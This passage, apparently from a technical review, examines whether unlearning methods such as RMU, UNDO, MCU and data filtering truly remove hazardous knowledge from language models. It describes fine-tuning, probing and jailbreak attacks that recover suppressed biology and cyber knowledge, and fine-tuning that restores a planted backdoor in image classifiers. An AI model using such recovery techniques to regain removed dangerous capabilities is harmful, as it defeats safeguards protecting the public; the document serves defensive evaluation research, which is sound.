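For the three collections of facts that the model had learned in its main training, the attack brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the original model's, whichever unlearning method was used. Stronger edits didn't prevent this. On Years, RMU was applied strongly enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, and the attack still recovered much of what the model had known about the forget set.

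The 88% is what Deeb and Roger call the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the edited model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same attack}}.$$

The original model gets the same fine-tuning, so practice with the question format raises both numbers. But the rate doesn't start at zero. If the original model scores 70% and chance is 25%, an edited model with nothing left to recover still has a rate of 25/70, or 36%. One that scores 62% has a rate of 89%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives

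$$\frac{62 - 25}{70 - 25} = 82\%.$$

The second figure can be interpreted as the share of the knowledge that the attack recovered. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, so that it scores $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 70% then means that it knows 60% of the answers, and a score of 62% means that it knows about 49%. The attack has therefore recovered 49/60 of the knowledge, or about 82%.

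If a model that never learned the facts scores more than 25% after the attack, it is better to subtract that model's score. Using the 31.2% score from the birthdays changes the result in the example to 79%. The methods that Deeb and Roger tested still fail with any of these corrections, but the corrections matter a lot for edits with low recovery rates.

### Why facts added by fine-tuning flatter a method

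On Random Birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. If the original model scores close to 100%, a model that never learned the birthdays would have a rate of about 31%, so by this test those two methods had removed nearly all of the knowledge.

The model had learned the birthdays, unlike the other facts, in a short round of fine-tuning just before the edit. Deeb and Roger suspect that such training makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If they are right, a method can succeed on invented facts but fail on the facts a developer needs to remove, which the model learned during its main training. Sondej and colleagues avoid TOFU and MUSE for this reason.

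The birthday result should be treated with some care. An early version of the dataset accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and with that version the attack did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result for the two methods reversed. It isn't obvious why a few repeated names would matter so much.

Later work on TOFU shows a similar difference between methods. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained models on a tenth of the forget set and measured how much of the true answer the models' output contained. Retraining raised this share from 14% to 88% for RMU, close to the original model's 90%, but only from 19% to 45% for gradient difference. Testing on facts added by fine-tuning therefore doesn't exaggerate every method's success equally, and a ranking of methods on such facts may not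 hold for other facts.

### Neurons that mask knowledge

Yang and colleagues looked inside edited models to see how they hid facts. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation $h_i$ by the derivative of the right answer's probability $P$ with respect to that activation:

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}.$$

Neurons with a positive $A_i$ support the answer, and those with a negative $A_i$ oppose it. Suppose the supporting neurons add up to +10 and the opposing ones to −2. An edit could bring the total to zero by reducing the support from +10 to +2, which would erase much of the knowledge. It could also leave the support at +10 and strengthen the opposition from −2 to −10. The model would then stop giving the answer, but further training that disturbed the opposing neurons would let the answer return.

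In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the common methods generally added opposition to the knowledge more than they reduced support for it. Yang and colleagues call the new opposing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons". Their own method, SSIUU, is gradient difference with an added penalty that discourages growth in the opposition, so the edit has to reduce the support instead.

They tested SSIUU on questions about celebrities, whose answers the model had learned in its main training. After retraining on a tenth of the deleted questions, a model edited with gradient difference answered 48% of the remaining deleted questions correctly, compared with 15% for SSIUU. After retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions instead, the figures were 33% and 13%. NPO was almost as resistant as SSIUU on this model, with 18% and 19% in the two tests, though less so on a Qwen model.

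The questions had three options, so guessing would score 33%. Yang and colleagues counted only questions that the edited model had got wrong, so every method started at zero and could end up below chance. A score of 48% is therefore good evidence that knowledge came back, while 15% mostly shows that the model kept giving its wrong answers. To find out whether any of the knowledge remained, we would need the score of a model that had never learned these facts, on questions chosen in the same way.

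Their measurements inside the model help a little. They tested whether the activations at each layer favoured the right answer over a random alternative. After gradient difference, the activations in some later layers favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time. Chance is 50%, so those layers still distinguished right from wrong. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

### Edits that an attacker's training doesn't reach

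Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the weakness of earlier methods through principal components, the directions along which a model's activations vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and mainly encode what many texts share, such as the topic, while the minor components carry more of what is specific to each text.

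In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning changed activations mostly along the dominant components, and fine-tuning attacks often reversed more than 90% of that change. This makes sense, because training on almost any text about the same subject affects the directions that those texts share. In a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change along component $k$ that an attack reverses in $t$ steps:

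$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, t).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along the component and $c$ is a positive constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, an attack that has reversed 99% of the change along the first has reversed only about 4.5% along the second.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the edit acts mainly on the minor ones. It works best with a related technique from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, which removes common components from the gradients. Xiao and colleagues combined both techniques with RMU and with MLP breaking, a loss that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. The table gives accuracies on held-out facts before and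 after the attacker retrained the model on $T$.

| | WMDP cyber | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
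| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

This is a big improvement on the 2024 results. On the cybersecurity questions, RMU's score after the attack corresponds to 91% of the original model's advantage over chance, compared with 20% for the score in the last row. On the biology questions, the score in the last row corresponds to about 4%. The edits in that row lowered general accuracy on MMLU by about one point or less, while RMU alone lowered it by between 8 and 20 points.

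CIR accounts for most of the gain. Adding MCU to plain MLP breaking lowered the cybersecurity score after the attack from 55.8% to 52.0%, whereas adding CIR lowered it to 37.2%. Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the choice of components mattered by removing the same number of middling or random components instead of the dominant ones. The scores after the attack were 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone.

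Some papers report the increase in accuracy during the attack instead of the final score, which can mislead. MLP breaking with CIR started at 20.2% on cybersecurity, which is below chance, so part of its 17-point increase only brought it back up to chance.

Sondej and colleagues take a similar approach in RepSelect, which damps the dominant components of the gradients instead of deleting them. When they simulated an attacker, 34% of the weight changes within the directions they analysed fell along the 50 most dominant ones. The share was 33% to 41% for four common unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. They also give the model a temporary add-on that makes it show the unwanted behaviour during the edit, since the edit may otherwise miss behaviour the model doesn't normally display.

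They compared RepSelect with five older methods on five datasets and three models. After a fine-tuning attack, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best older method. These ratios depend partly on the rules of the comparison. Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount, and within that limit NPO and RMU hardly lowered the probability of the biology answers even before the attack.

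The absolute figures for knowledge are still impressive. On held-out biology facts, Llama gave the right answer a probability per token of 0.017 after the edit and 0.033 after the attack. RepSelect did less well on behaviour. On harmful requests about animals, the attack brought the probability per token back to within about 13% of its original value. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token makes one particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely, because $0.87^{50}$ is about 0.001. But an attacker doesn't need one particular wording, and the lost probability may have gone to other answers that are just as harmful.

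Another approach tries to make the unlearning harder to undo. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes NPO as leaving the weights at a sharp minimum, where a small change undoes the unlearning. Sharpness-aware training therefore looks for the small change to the weights that would best restore the knowledge, and trains the model to withstand it. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, this sometimes helped slightly, but it often lowered the model's other abilities.

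### A failed attack proves little

The definition of the best method takes a maximum over all attacks, but an evaluator can only try some, so the highest accuracy found is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. Deeb and Roger give the example of an edit that hides each fact in a separate part of the model. Their test would probably miss this, because learning to reveal the facts in $T$ might not reveal those in $V$.

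Sondej and colleagues tried to answer this objection by testing an attacker who knows how RepSelect works and aims the fine-tuning at the components it edits. This attacker recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The result rules out one obvious way of exploiting the method, but someone may find a better one, and Sondej and colleagues invite others to try.

Knowledge that one method fails to recover may still be recoverable by another. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, fine-tuned image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class of images, and mostly failed to restore the class without harming the rest of the model. But the images of the deleted class still formed a cluster in the model's representations. An attack that used this cluster restored high accuracy on the class from a handful of example images, with little harm to the other classes.

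That success also needs a control, because the attack adapts a technique for recognising new classes from a few examples, and a classifier that never saw the deleted class may still group its images together. The restored accuracy must exceed what the same attack achieves on a classifier retrained without that class to show that something was left.

Even harmless rewording can reveal knowledge that a test missed. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examines edited models that seemed to match a retrained one on the wordings used for training and unlearning. On new paraphrases, their average loss on the deleted facts was 2.82 nats lower than the loss of a model that had never learned them. A difference of that size makes a fact about 17 times as probable.

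### Slower recovery and the attacker's budget

Some defences make fine-tuning harder without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise, which adds noise to the representations of harmful text. When they searched widely over training settings, their attack reached the same accuracy as on the original model. An evaluator who had tried only a few settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

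The theory behind MCU is open to the same objection. Its formula implies that an attacker who needs 100 times as many steps to reverse a change along a minor component will still reverse it eventually. Xiao and colleagues reply that minor components encode details specific to single texts, so the gradients from an attacker's other texts mostly cancel out along those components. If so, more training on related material won't bring the details back. Their experiments support this argument for the attacks they ran, but can't show whether it holds for a much larger one.

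Published results vary a lot with how much data and training the attacker uses. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model edited with NPO scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions. Three passes of relearning raised this to 51%, and in another test 60 forget-set examples raised it to 63%. A version with an added defence scored only 36% after 60 examples. Anyone who reports that a model resists relearning therefore has to state how much of each the attacker had.

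Resistance also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) found that their method, *BLADE*, held up well against attackers who could only send prompts, but became weaker when someone with the weights fine-tuned the model on the original forget data. An attacker who has all of that data may not need to recover it from the model, but one who has only part of it could still use the model to recover the rest.

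A defender can accept an edit that only slows recovery, as long as it slows recovery enough. With enough data and computing power, an attacker can teach dangerous knowledge to any capable model, including one that never had it. If recovering the knowledge from the edited model takes as much data and computing power as teaching it to a model that never had it, the attacker gains nothing from whatever the edit left behind.

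This comparison of training effort also works for skills. The independent-facts test doesn't, because nobody can split programming, for example, into two parts so that practice on one teaches nothing about the other. For a skill, the evaluator has to use a relearning attack and compare the result with that of a model that never had the skill.

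## Whether matching a retrained model's outputs removes the capability

An edited model can match a retrained model's outputs and still have the capability in its weights. Lee and colleagues, who proposed distillation as a removal method, showed this in June 2025. They trained an oracle that never saw the forget data, then trained the original model to copy the oracle's outputs. No developer would do this in practice, since anyone who has the oracle can release it instead. But it gives the best possible result of training on outputs, so it tests whether matching a retrained model's behaviour is enough.

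### The same outputs from different starting weights

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment in two settings. In the first, the ability to remove was Korean. They trained the original model, which had 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and trained the oracle only on the English. In the second, the abilities to remove were multiplication and division, and the models had about 300 million weights. They trained the original on all four operations of arithmetic and the oracle on only addition and subtraction, and trained both on ordinary English text as well.

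To make one model copy another, they minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions,

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

where $p(w)$ is the oracle's probability that the next token is $w$, and $q(w)$ is the copying model's. $D$ is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. The training text included the forget data, so the original model learned to respond to Korean as a model that had never read any would respond. The divergence fell almost to zero.

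They also trained a second copy of the oracle in the same way, with the same architecture but starting from random weights. Then they attacked all three models by fine-tuning them on the forget data for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean in the language setting). They tried ten learning rates and, at each point, reported the result from the one that had recovered the most.

The original model that had been matched to the oracle regained the lost ability much faster than the oracle learned it. The copy that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. This happened in both settings and at every learning rate.

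The two copies were trained on the same text to match the same teacher, and their outputs ended up nearly the same, but they started from different weights. Whatever made relearning fast must therefore have been in the original weights, and training on outputs did not remove it.

One alternative explanation is that the matched original had more training. It had completed a full training run before it began to copy the oracle, and the other copy hadn't. A better control would have started from a model given the same amount of extra training on something unrelated, such as more English. Extra training on English seems unlikely to help much with Korean, but extra training on addition might well help with multiplication.

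The matched model nearly meets retrain equivalence in its outputs but not in its weights, and anyone who has the weights can expose the difference by fine-tuning the model.

### Features that are present but disconnected

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no score based on outputs can rule out this kind of residue. Take any model $g$, for example a retrained one, whose last hidden layer computes the features $h_g(x)$, and let $h_f(x)$ be the corresponding features of the original model. Build a new model that computes both, but disconnect the original's features from the output, like the spare unit that held Aidan Li's birth year:

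$$z(x) = W_g\,h_g(x) + W_f\,h_f(x), \qquad W_f = 0.$$

The scores $z(x)$ equal those of $g$, but a linear probe on the hidden layer can still recover anything it could recover from the original model.

Fine-tuning would reconnect these features very quickly. If $p$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, and $y$ has a 1 for the right answer and zeros elsewhere, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $W_f$ is

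$$(p - y)\,h_f(x)^{\top}.$$

This doesn't depend on $W_f$, so the zero weights change from the first step on any example the model gets wrong. A model that lacks the features must first build them in its earlier layers. Nobody has shown that the matched model in Lee and colleagues' experiment has this exact structure, but the construction shows how two models with identical outputs can relearn at very different speeds.

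Bhattacharjee and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers with a planted backdoor. The attacker had poisoned some of the training photographs so that a trigger pattern made the model answer wrongly, and the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images. Editing one layer lowered the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Retraining without the known poisoned images left it at 76% to 100%, because the model still learned the trigger from the poisoned images that remained. The edit looked much better than retraining when judged by outputs, but the earlier layers still encoded the trigger, and one to ten steps of further training brought it back. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored the backdoor, but the same step had almost no effect on a model that had never had it.

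They recommend probing the hidden layers as well, and comparing the result with several models retrained from different random seeds. Probes can often find the deleted material in a retrained model too, so it would be a mistake to require that they find nothing. For example, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models on text with the medical content filtered out, then trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did only slightly worse than on an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. They did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could apparently recognise medical text as unfamiliar without knowing much about what was in it.

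### Distillation from an unlearned model

The result from the copy that started from random weights suggests a way to remove an ability, but a developer has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore tested whether an ordinary unlearned model could be the teacher instead, a procedure they call unlearn-and-distill.

They suppressed the ability in the teacher with three methods: gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy. Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. The student starts from random weights and still sees Korean text during distillation, but it learns to match the teacher's nearly useless predictions for that text and never trains on the actual next words.

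The distilled models relearned the forgotten abilities much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the teacher affected how well the student resisted relearning. In arithmetic, the maximum-entropy teacher got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. The RMU teacher got 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant.

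Training a new model costs about as much as retraining. The developer saves mainly on sorting the data, because suppressing an ability required labels for less than 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it. For companies that already distil their models, suppressing the ability first adds little cost.

For everyone else there is the cheaper variant with a shrunken and noised copy of the teacher as the student. Lee and colleagues call it UNDO, for unlearn, noise, distill on outputs, and start the student from these weights:

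$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights like those that normally start a training run, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the suppressed model itself, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a new random network. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and has 6% of a random weight added. Distillation then repairs the student until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the training data once.

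UNDO's benefit was measured as the share of the gap between plain unlearning and data filtering that it closes. For example, if after an attack the unlearned model gets 80% of multiplication problems right, a model trained on filtered data gets 20%, and the UNDO model gets 35%, then UNDO has closed 45 of the 60 points, or 75%. For Korean, this share rose roughly in line with $\alpha$, while for arithmetic it improved little until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of data filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute.

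The amount of noise made much less difference than $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues against predicting resistance from how far the weights have moved, though these results might suggest that moving them far enough is sufficient. Its reason is that a large change may fall mostly on weights that matter for the retain set, while a small one may hit exactly the weights that the forgotten ability needs. UNDO damages everything and relies on the repair to restore only what the teacher still shows.

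This repair was the main difficulty when Lee and colleagues moved to a real model, Gemma-2-2B, and the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. Google had trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, but Lee and colleagues could distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. With $\alpha = 0.6$, MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 25%, the same as guessing. They settled for $\alpha = 0.25$, which lowered MMLU accuracy by about five points on average.

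At that setting, UNDO made both RMU and maximum entropy more resistant to relearning, on biology and on cybersecurity, against attackers who tried several datasets and training methods. But other methods designed for robustness offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation and expect a company with the full training data to do better. This is plausible given their results on small models, but they didn't test it. They also had no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material to compare against, so the WMDP results show that UNDO slowed relearning, but not whether the resulting model matched one that had never had the knowledge.

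### Fine-tuning a model that never saw the data

If the original weights are the problem, a model trained from scratch on filtered data should resist elicitation well. *Deep Ignorance* tested this in August 2025 on a much larger scale. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a final stage that used more specialised text.

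They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one treated with circuit breaking. Like RMU, circuit breaking suppresses knowledge by changing activations. It trains small additions to the model until hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. Before any attack, circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and slightly worse when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

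The two methods performed differently under fine-tuning. The attack trained the models for about 10,000 steps on the WMDP forget set, 305 million tokens of biology text. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted it more than ten times better than any of the alternatives. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

A second attack used only Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. The circuit-breaking defence quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The Wikipedia text couldn't have taught any of the models the answers, so this is probably the study's clearest evidence that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models lacked it.

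Filtering was a much weaker safeguard when the information was in the prompt. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented the model from using the abstract, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model combined the two protections. But no defence held up when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

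The filter may still have kept the knowledge out of the model, since a person who has never studied virology can also answer a question after reading the relevant page. But ignorance is a weak safeguard when the missing information is easy to look up, particularly for models that can search the web. *Deep Ignorance* points out that the model may then add little, since the attacker could use the same search tool directly.

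These results generalise only to a limited extent, partly because the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so there wasn't much knowledge to keep out. A filtered model's value as a reference also depends on its filter. Rathi and Radford compared two filters on models with 1.8 billion weights by measuring how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each model's loss down to that of an unfiltered model. The attacker needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as for a model edited with RMU when the filter removed whole documents, but 13 times as many when it removed individual medical tokens wherever they occurred. Using the document-filtered model as the reference would therefore make RMU look nearly as good as never having seen the data.

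### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering mistakes are permanent. If the filter misses a document, the model learns from it. Several groups have therefore tried to train on everything while steering the unwanted knowledge into a part of the network that they can delete later.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For certain articles with other labels, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

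They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology articles as well as a normally trained model. This took 350 steps, as it did for a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model edited with RMU needed 50 steps. The method slowed general learning by about 5%.

The method also worked well when labels were missing. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, the model was trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish that nobody had labelled for removal. After the deletion, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. Once the labelled examples had caused Spanish to be stored in one part of the model, most of what it learned from the unlabelled ones was stored there too.

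In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used separate modules for several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module gave results close to those of a model trained without that module's subject. One training run could therefore replace five runs that each filter out a different subject.

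This approach is much harder to apply to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added removable parts to a model that already had hazardous knowledge, and trained it with the same rule about which weights could change. After those parts were removed, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP. The rule keeps new text from changing the old weights, but it doesn't remove the hazardous knowledge already in them. The full method also needed unlearning training on the old weights and a final clean-up after the parts were deleted.

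### Absolute and relative resistance

Filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning does, but it is still cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a single fine-tuning run of the kind used in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50, and that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filter for less than $100.

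Their own experiments used models that predict protein sequences instead of text. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data, which lowered the models' performance on viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing families then restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but at most about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion weights.

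*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 steps isn't very many, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. The researchers expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data, which may take money and expert help. If so, the protection depends partly on that data being scarce and would weaken if someone published a suitable dataset.

It helps to distinguish two kinds of resistance. Let $T_M(a)$ be the least fine-tuning with which any attack can bring model $M$ to a level of ability $a$. Absolute resistance would mean that $T_M(a)$ is beyond any attacker's means, even one who has all the deleted data. No model that can still learn from new text has it. Relative resistance compares the edited model with a retrained one:

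$$\rho(a) = \frac{T_{\text{edited}}(a)}{T_{\text{retrained}}(a)}.$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the edit left the attacker a head start. Evaluators can only estimate $T$ from the attacks they have tried, so both the numerator and the denominator may be too high. They also have to state the level of ability the attacker must reach, because the ratio can depend on it. The model from which Shilov and colleagues had deleted biology was ahead of the strictly filtered one for the first 150 steps of the attack, but both reached the target together.

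The ratio can also be greater than 1. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of these documents. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring the loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights, along with those of Shilov and colleagues.

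| Study | Model under attack | Tokens needed | Tokens for the filtered model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Edited with RMU | 13 million | 92 million | 0.14 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Reserved weights deleted | 92 million | 92 million | 1.0 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered, then edited with RMU | 0.15 million | 0.10 million | 1.5 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million | 0.10 million | 20 |

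RMU has a ratio above 1 in the third row because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that had not been trained on the medical documents, so the model had little knowledge of them for RMU to suppress.

The token counts for Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model are suspiciously small. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. The loss on medical papers also depends on their style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, and the unfiltered model that set the target hadn't been fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning it on the same papers, as Deeb and Roger did with theirs, would have made the target fairer. The advantage of gradient ascent doesn't come only from style, though, because the model trained with it still scored below the filtered one on medical exam questions at the end of a longer attack.

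The highest figure in their results, 2.09 million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the model's training data, so even a 20-fold improvement leaves the number of tokens small.

This model's weights depend on the medical documents, because it trained on them in reverse. Before the attack, it did much worse on medical questions than the filtered model, which never saw the documents, so a test of retrain equivalence could tell the two apart. Like a score below chance, a score below that of the filtered model can be a sign of training on the documents, so it doesn't show that this model contains less of them.

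*UNO* (2025) reports a similar result for models that generate images of handwritten digits. After the same short relearning attack, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the deleted digit than a retrained model did. The pattern was different on other image datasets, so a developer can't assume that an edit that resists relearning better than retraining on one dataset will do so on another.

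## Whether the criteria can be ranked by the strength of the adversary

Every test of removal assumes an attacker. Linear guardedness assumes someone who can only fit a linear classifier to activations, while a relearning attack assumes someone who has the weights and some of the deleted data. If all such attackers formed one line from weakest to strongest, a developer would need to run only the hardest test, because a model that passed it would pass the rest. The obvious candidate for that line has eight steps:

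| Attacker | Sees | May change | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations at one layer | Nothing | Examples labelled with the attribute |
| Nonlinear probe | Activations at one layer | Nothing | The same labelled examples |
| Ordinary questions | The most probable answer | Nothing | The question |
| Paraphrase and repeated sampling | Many randomly drawn answers | The wording and the number of tries | The question |
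| Adversarial prompts | Answers, and in some attacks gradients | The whole input text | Some questions with their answers |
| Changes to activations | Everything the model computes | Activations while the model runs | Some questions with their answers |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The weights, by further training | Text that may have nothing to do with the deleted material |
| Full weights with related data | The weights | The weights, in any way | Some of the deleted facts or documents |

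Some of these steps are logical implications, while others are only usually true in experiments. The step from probes to questions does not make the adversary stronger.

### When resisting one attacker implies resisting another

One attacker contains another if it can carry out every attack the other can. The first attacker's best attack is then at least as good as the second's, so a model that resists the first also resists the second.

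Guardedness follows this rule. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of classifiers and $\mathcal{W}$ a larger family that includes it, such as linear classifiers and the neural networks that can imitate them. Suppose both families can make any constant prediction. Without the representation they reach the same loss, $H(Z)$. With it, the larger family does at least as well, so

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) \;\le\; H(Z) - H_{\mathcal{W}}(Z \mid X) = I_{\mathcal{W}}(X \to Z).$$

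If no adversary in the larger family can extract ε or more, then none in the smaller family can either. The converse is false. In the example of the four clusters, the class means are equal, but an adversary that can multiply the coordinates can still identify the class.

Prompting attackers can also be ranked, because a stronger one can do everything a weaker one can. Someone allowed to draw 128 answers can stop after one, and someone allowed to write any input can write an ordinary question. A language model receives each token as a vector, so an attacker who can choose those vectors can reproduce any prompt. An attacker with the weights can do all of this, and can also fit any probe and train the model further.

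The last attacker in the table can therefore do everything the others can, given at least as much time, computing power and data. Without that condition the claim is false, because a person with the weights and one hour on a small computer may recover less than a user who spends a month writing prompts.

These implications also concern the best attack available to each attacker, but evaluators run only a few attacks. A fine-tuning run doesn't search through prompts, so a model can withstand that run and still fail against a prompt that nobody tried.

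### A guarantee that covers every attack on the weights

(ε, δ)-unlearning in weights limits all eight attackers at once. Take any attack, from a single question to weeks of fine-tuning, and let $r$ stand for the random choices it makes. For each $r$, let $S_r$ be the set of weights against which the attack succeeds. The definition holds for every set of weights, so it holds for $S_r$. As before, $\Theta'$ stands for the unlearned weights and $\Theta_R$ for the retrained ones. Then

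$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{success against } \Theta') &= \mathbb{E}_r\left[P(\Theta' \in S_r)\right] \\
&\le \mathbb{E}_r\left[e^{\varepsilon} P(\Theta_R \in S_r) + \delta\right] \\
&= e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{success against } \Theta_R) + \delta.
\end{aligned}$$

This is the post-processing property of differential privacy, under which no calculation on the weights can weaken the guarantee. Expected accuracy over many questions is an average of such probabilities, so the same limit applies to it. Drawing 128 answers and keeping the best counts as one attack, so the limit doesn't grow with the number of tries.

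Suppose δ is zero and an attack gets the right birth year from 25% of retrained models. The same attack can succeed against at most 27.6% of unlearned models if ε = 0.1, and at most 68% if ε = 1. If ε = 3, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit on the attack's success.

The limit is relative to retraining. If fine-tuning on related documents teaches a retrained model 60% of the answers, the guarantee allows the unlearned model to reach 60% too. The guarantee also does not imply guardedness, because a model retrained without one patient's X-ray still encodes which of the other patients have chest tubes.

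Equivalence in outputs protects against fewer attackers than equivalence in weights. If two models give every answer the same probability on every prompt, any prompt will work equally well against both, however many samples the attacker takes. But this doesn't show that their weights are equivalent. The model that copied an oracle, for example, quickly relearned Korean. A match between only the most probable answers is weaker still, because two models may both answer that Aidan Li was born in 1961 while one gives 1965 a probability of 30% and the other 1%.

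### Probes and prompts

Resistance to probes doesn't guarantee resistance to prompts, even though a probe reads activations that ordinary users never see. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models don't reach high accuracy, yet people can still jailbreak those models. They cite 2024 work in which hand-written prompts succeeded even though RMU had resisted many automated attacks.

This is probably because the probe has to use activations that RMU has scrambled, whereas a jailbreak changes the input. If the new wording doesn't trigger the scrambling, the later layers get the information they need to produce the answer.

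Conversely, in the construction where a hidden layer computes the original model's features but nothing connects them to the output, a linear probe can read the features but no prompt can elicit them.

Resistance to probes and resistance to prompts are therefore separate properties. An evaluator could combine the two attackers by fitting probes to the activations that each jailbreak produces, which would create a stronger attacker than either alone. If the two kinds of probe are left out, the rest of the table is close to a true ranking by adversary strength, at least in theory.

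### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest practical test of this order in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from one Llama model with 8 billion weights, and saved eight copies at regular points during each method's training. They also included one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

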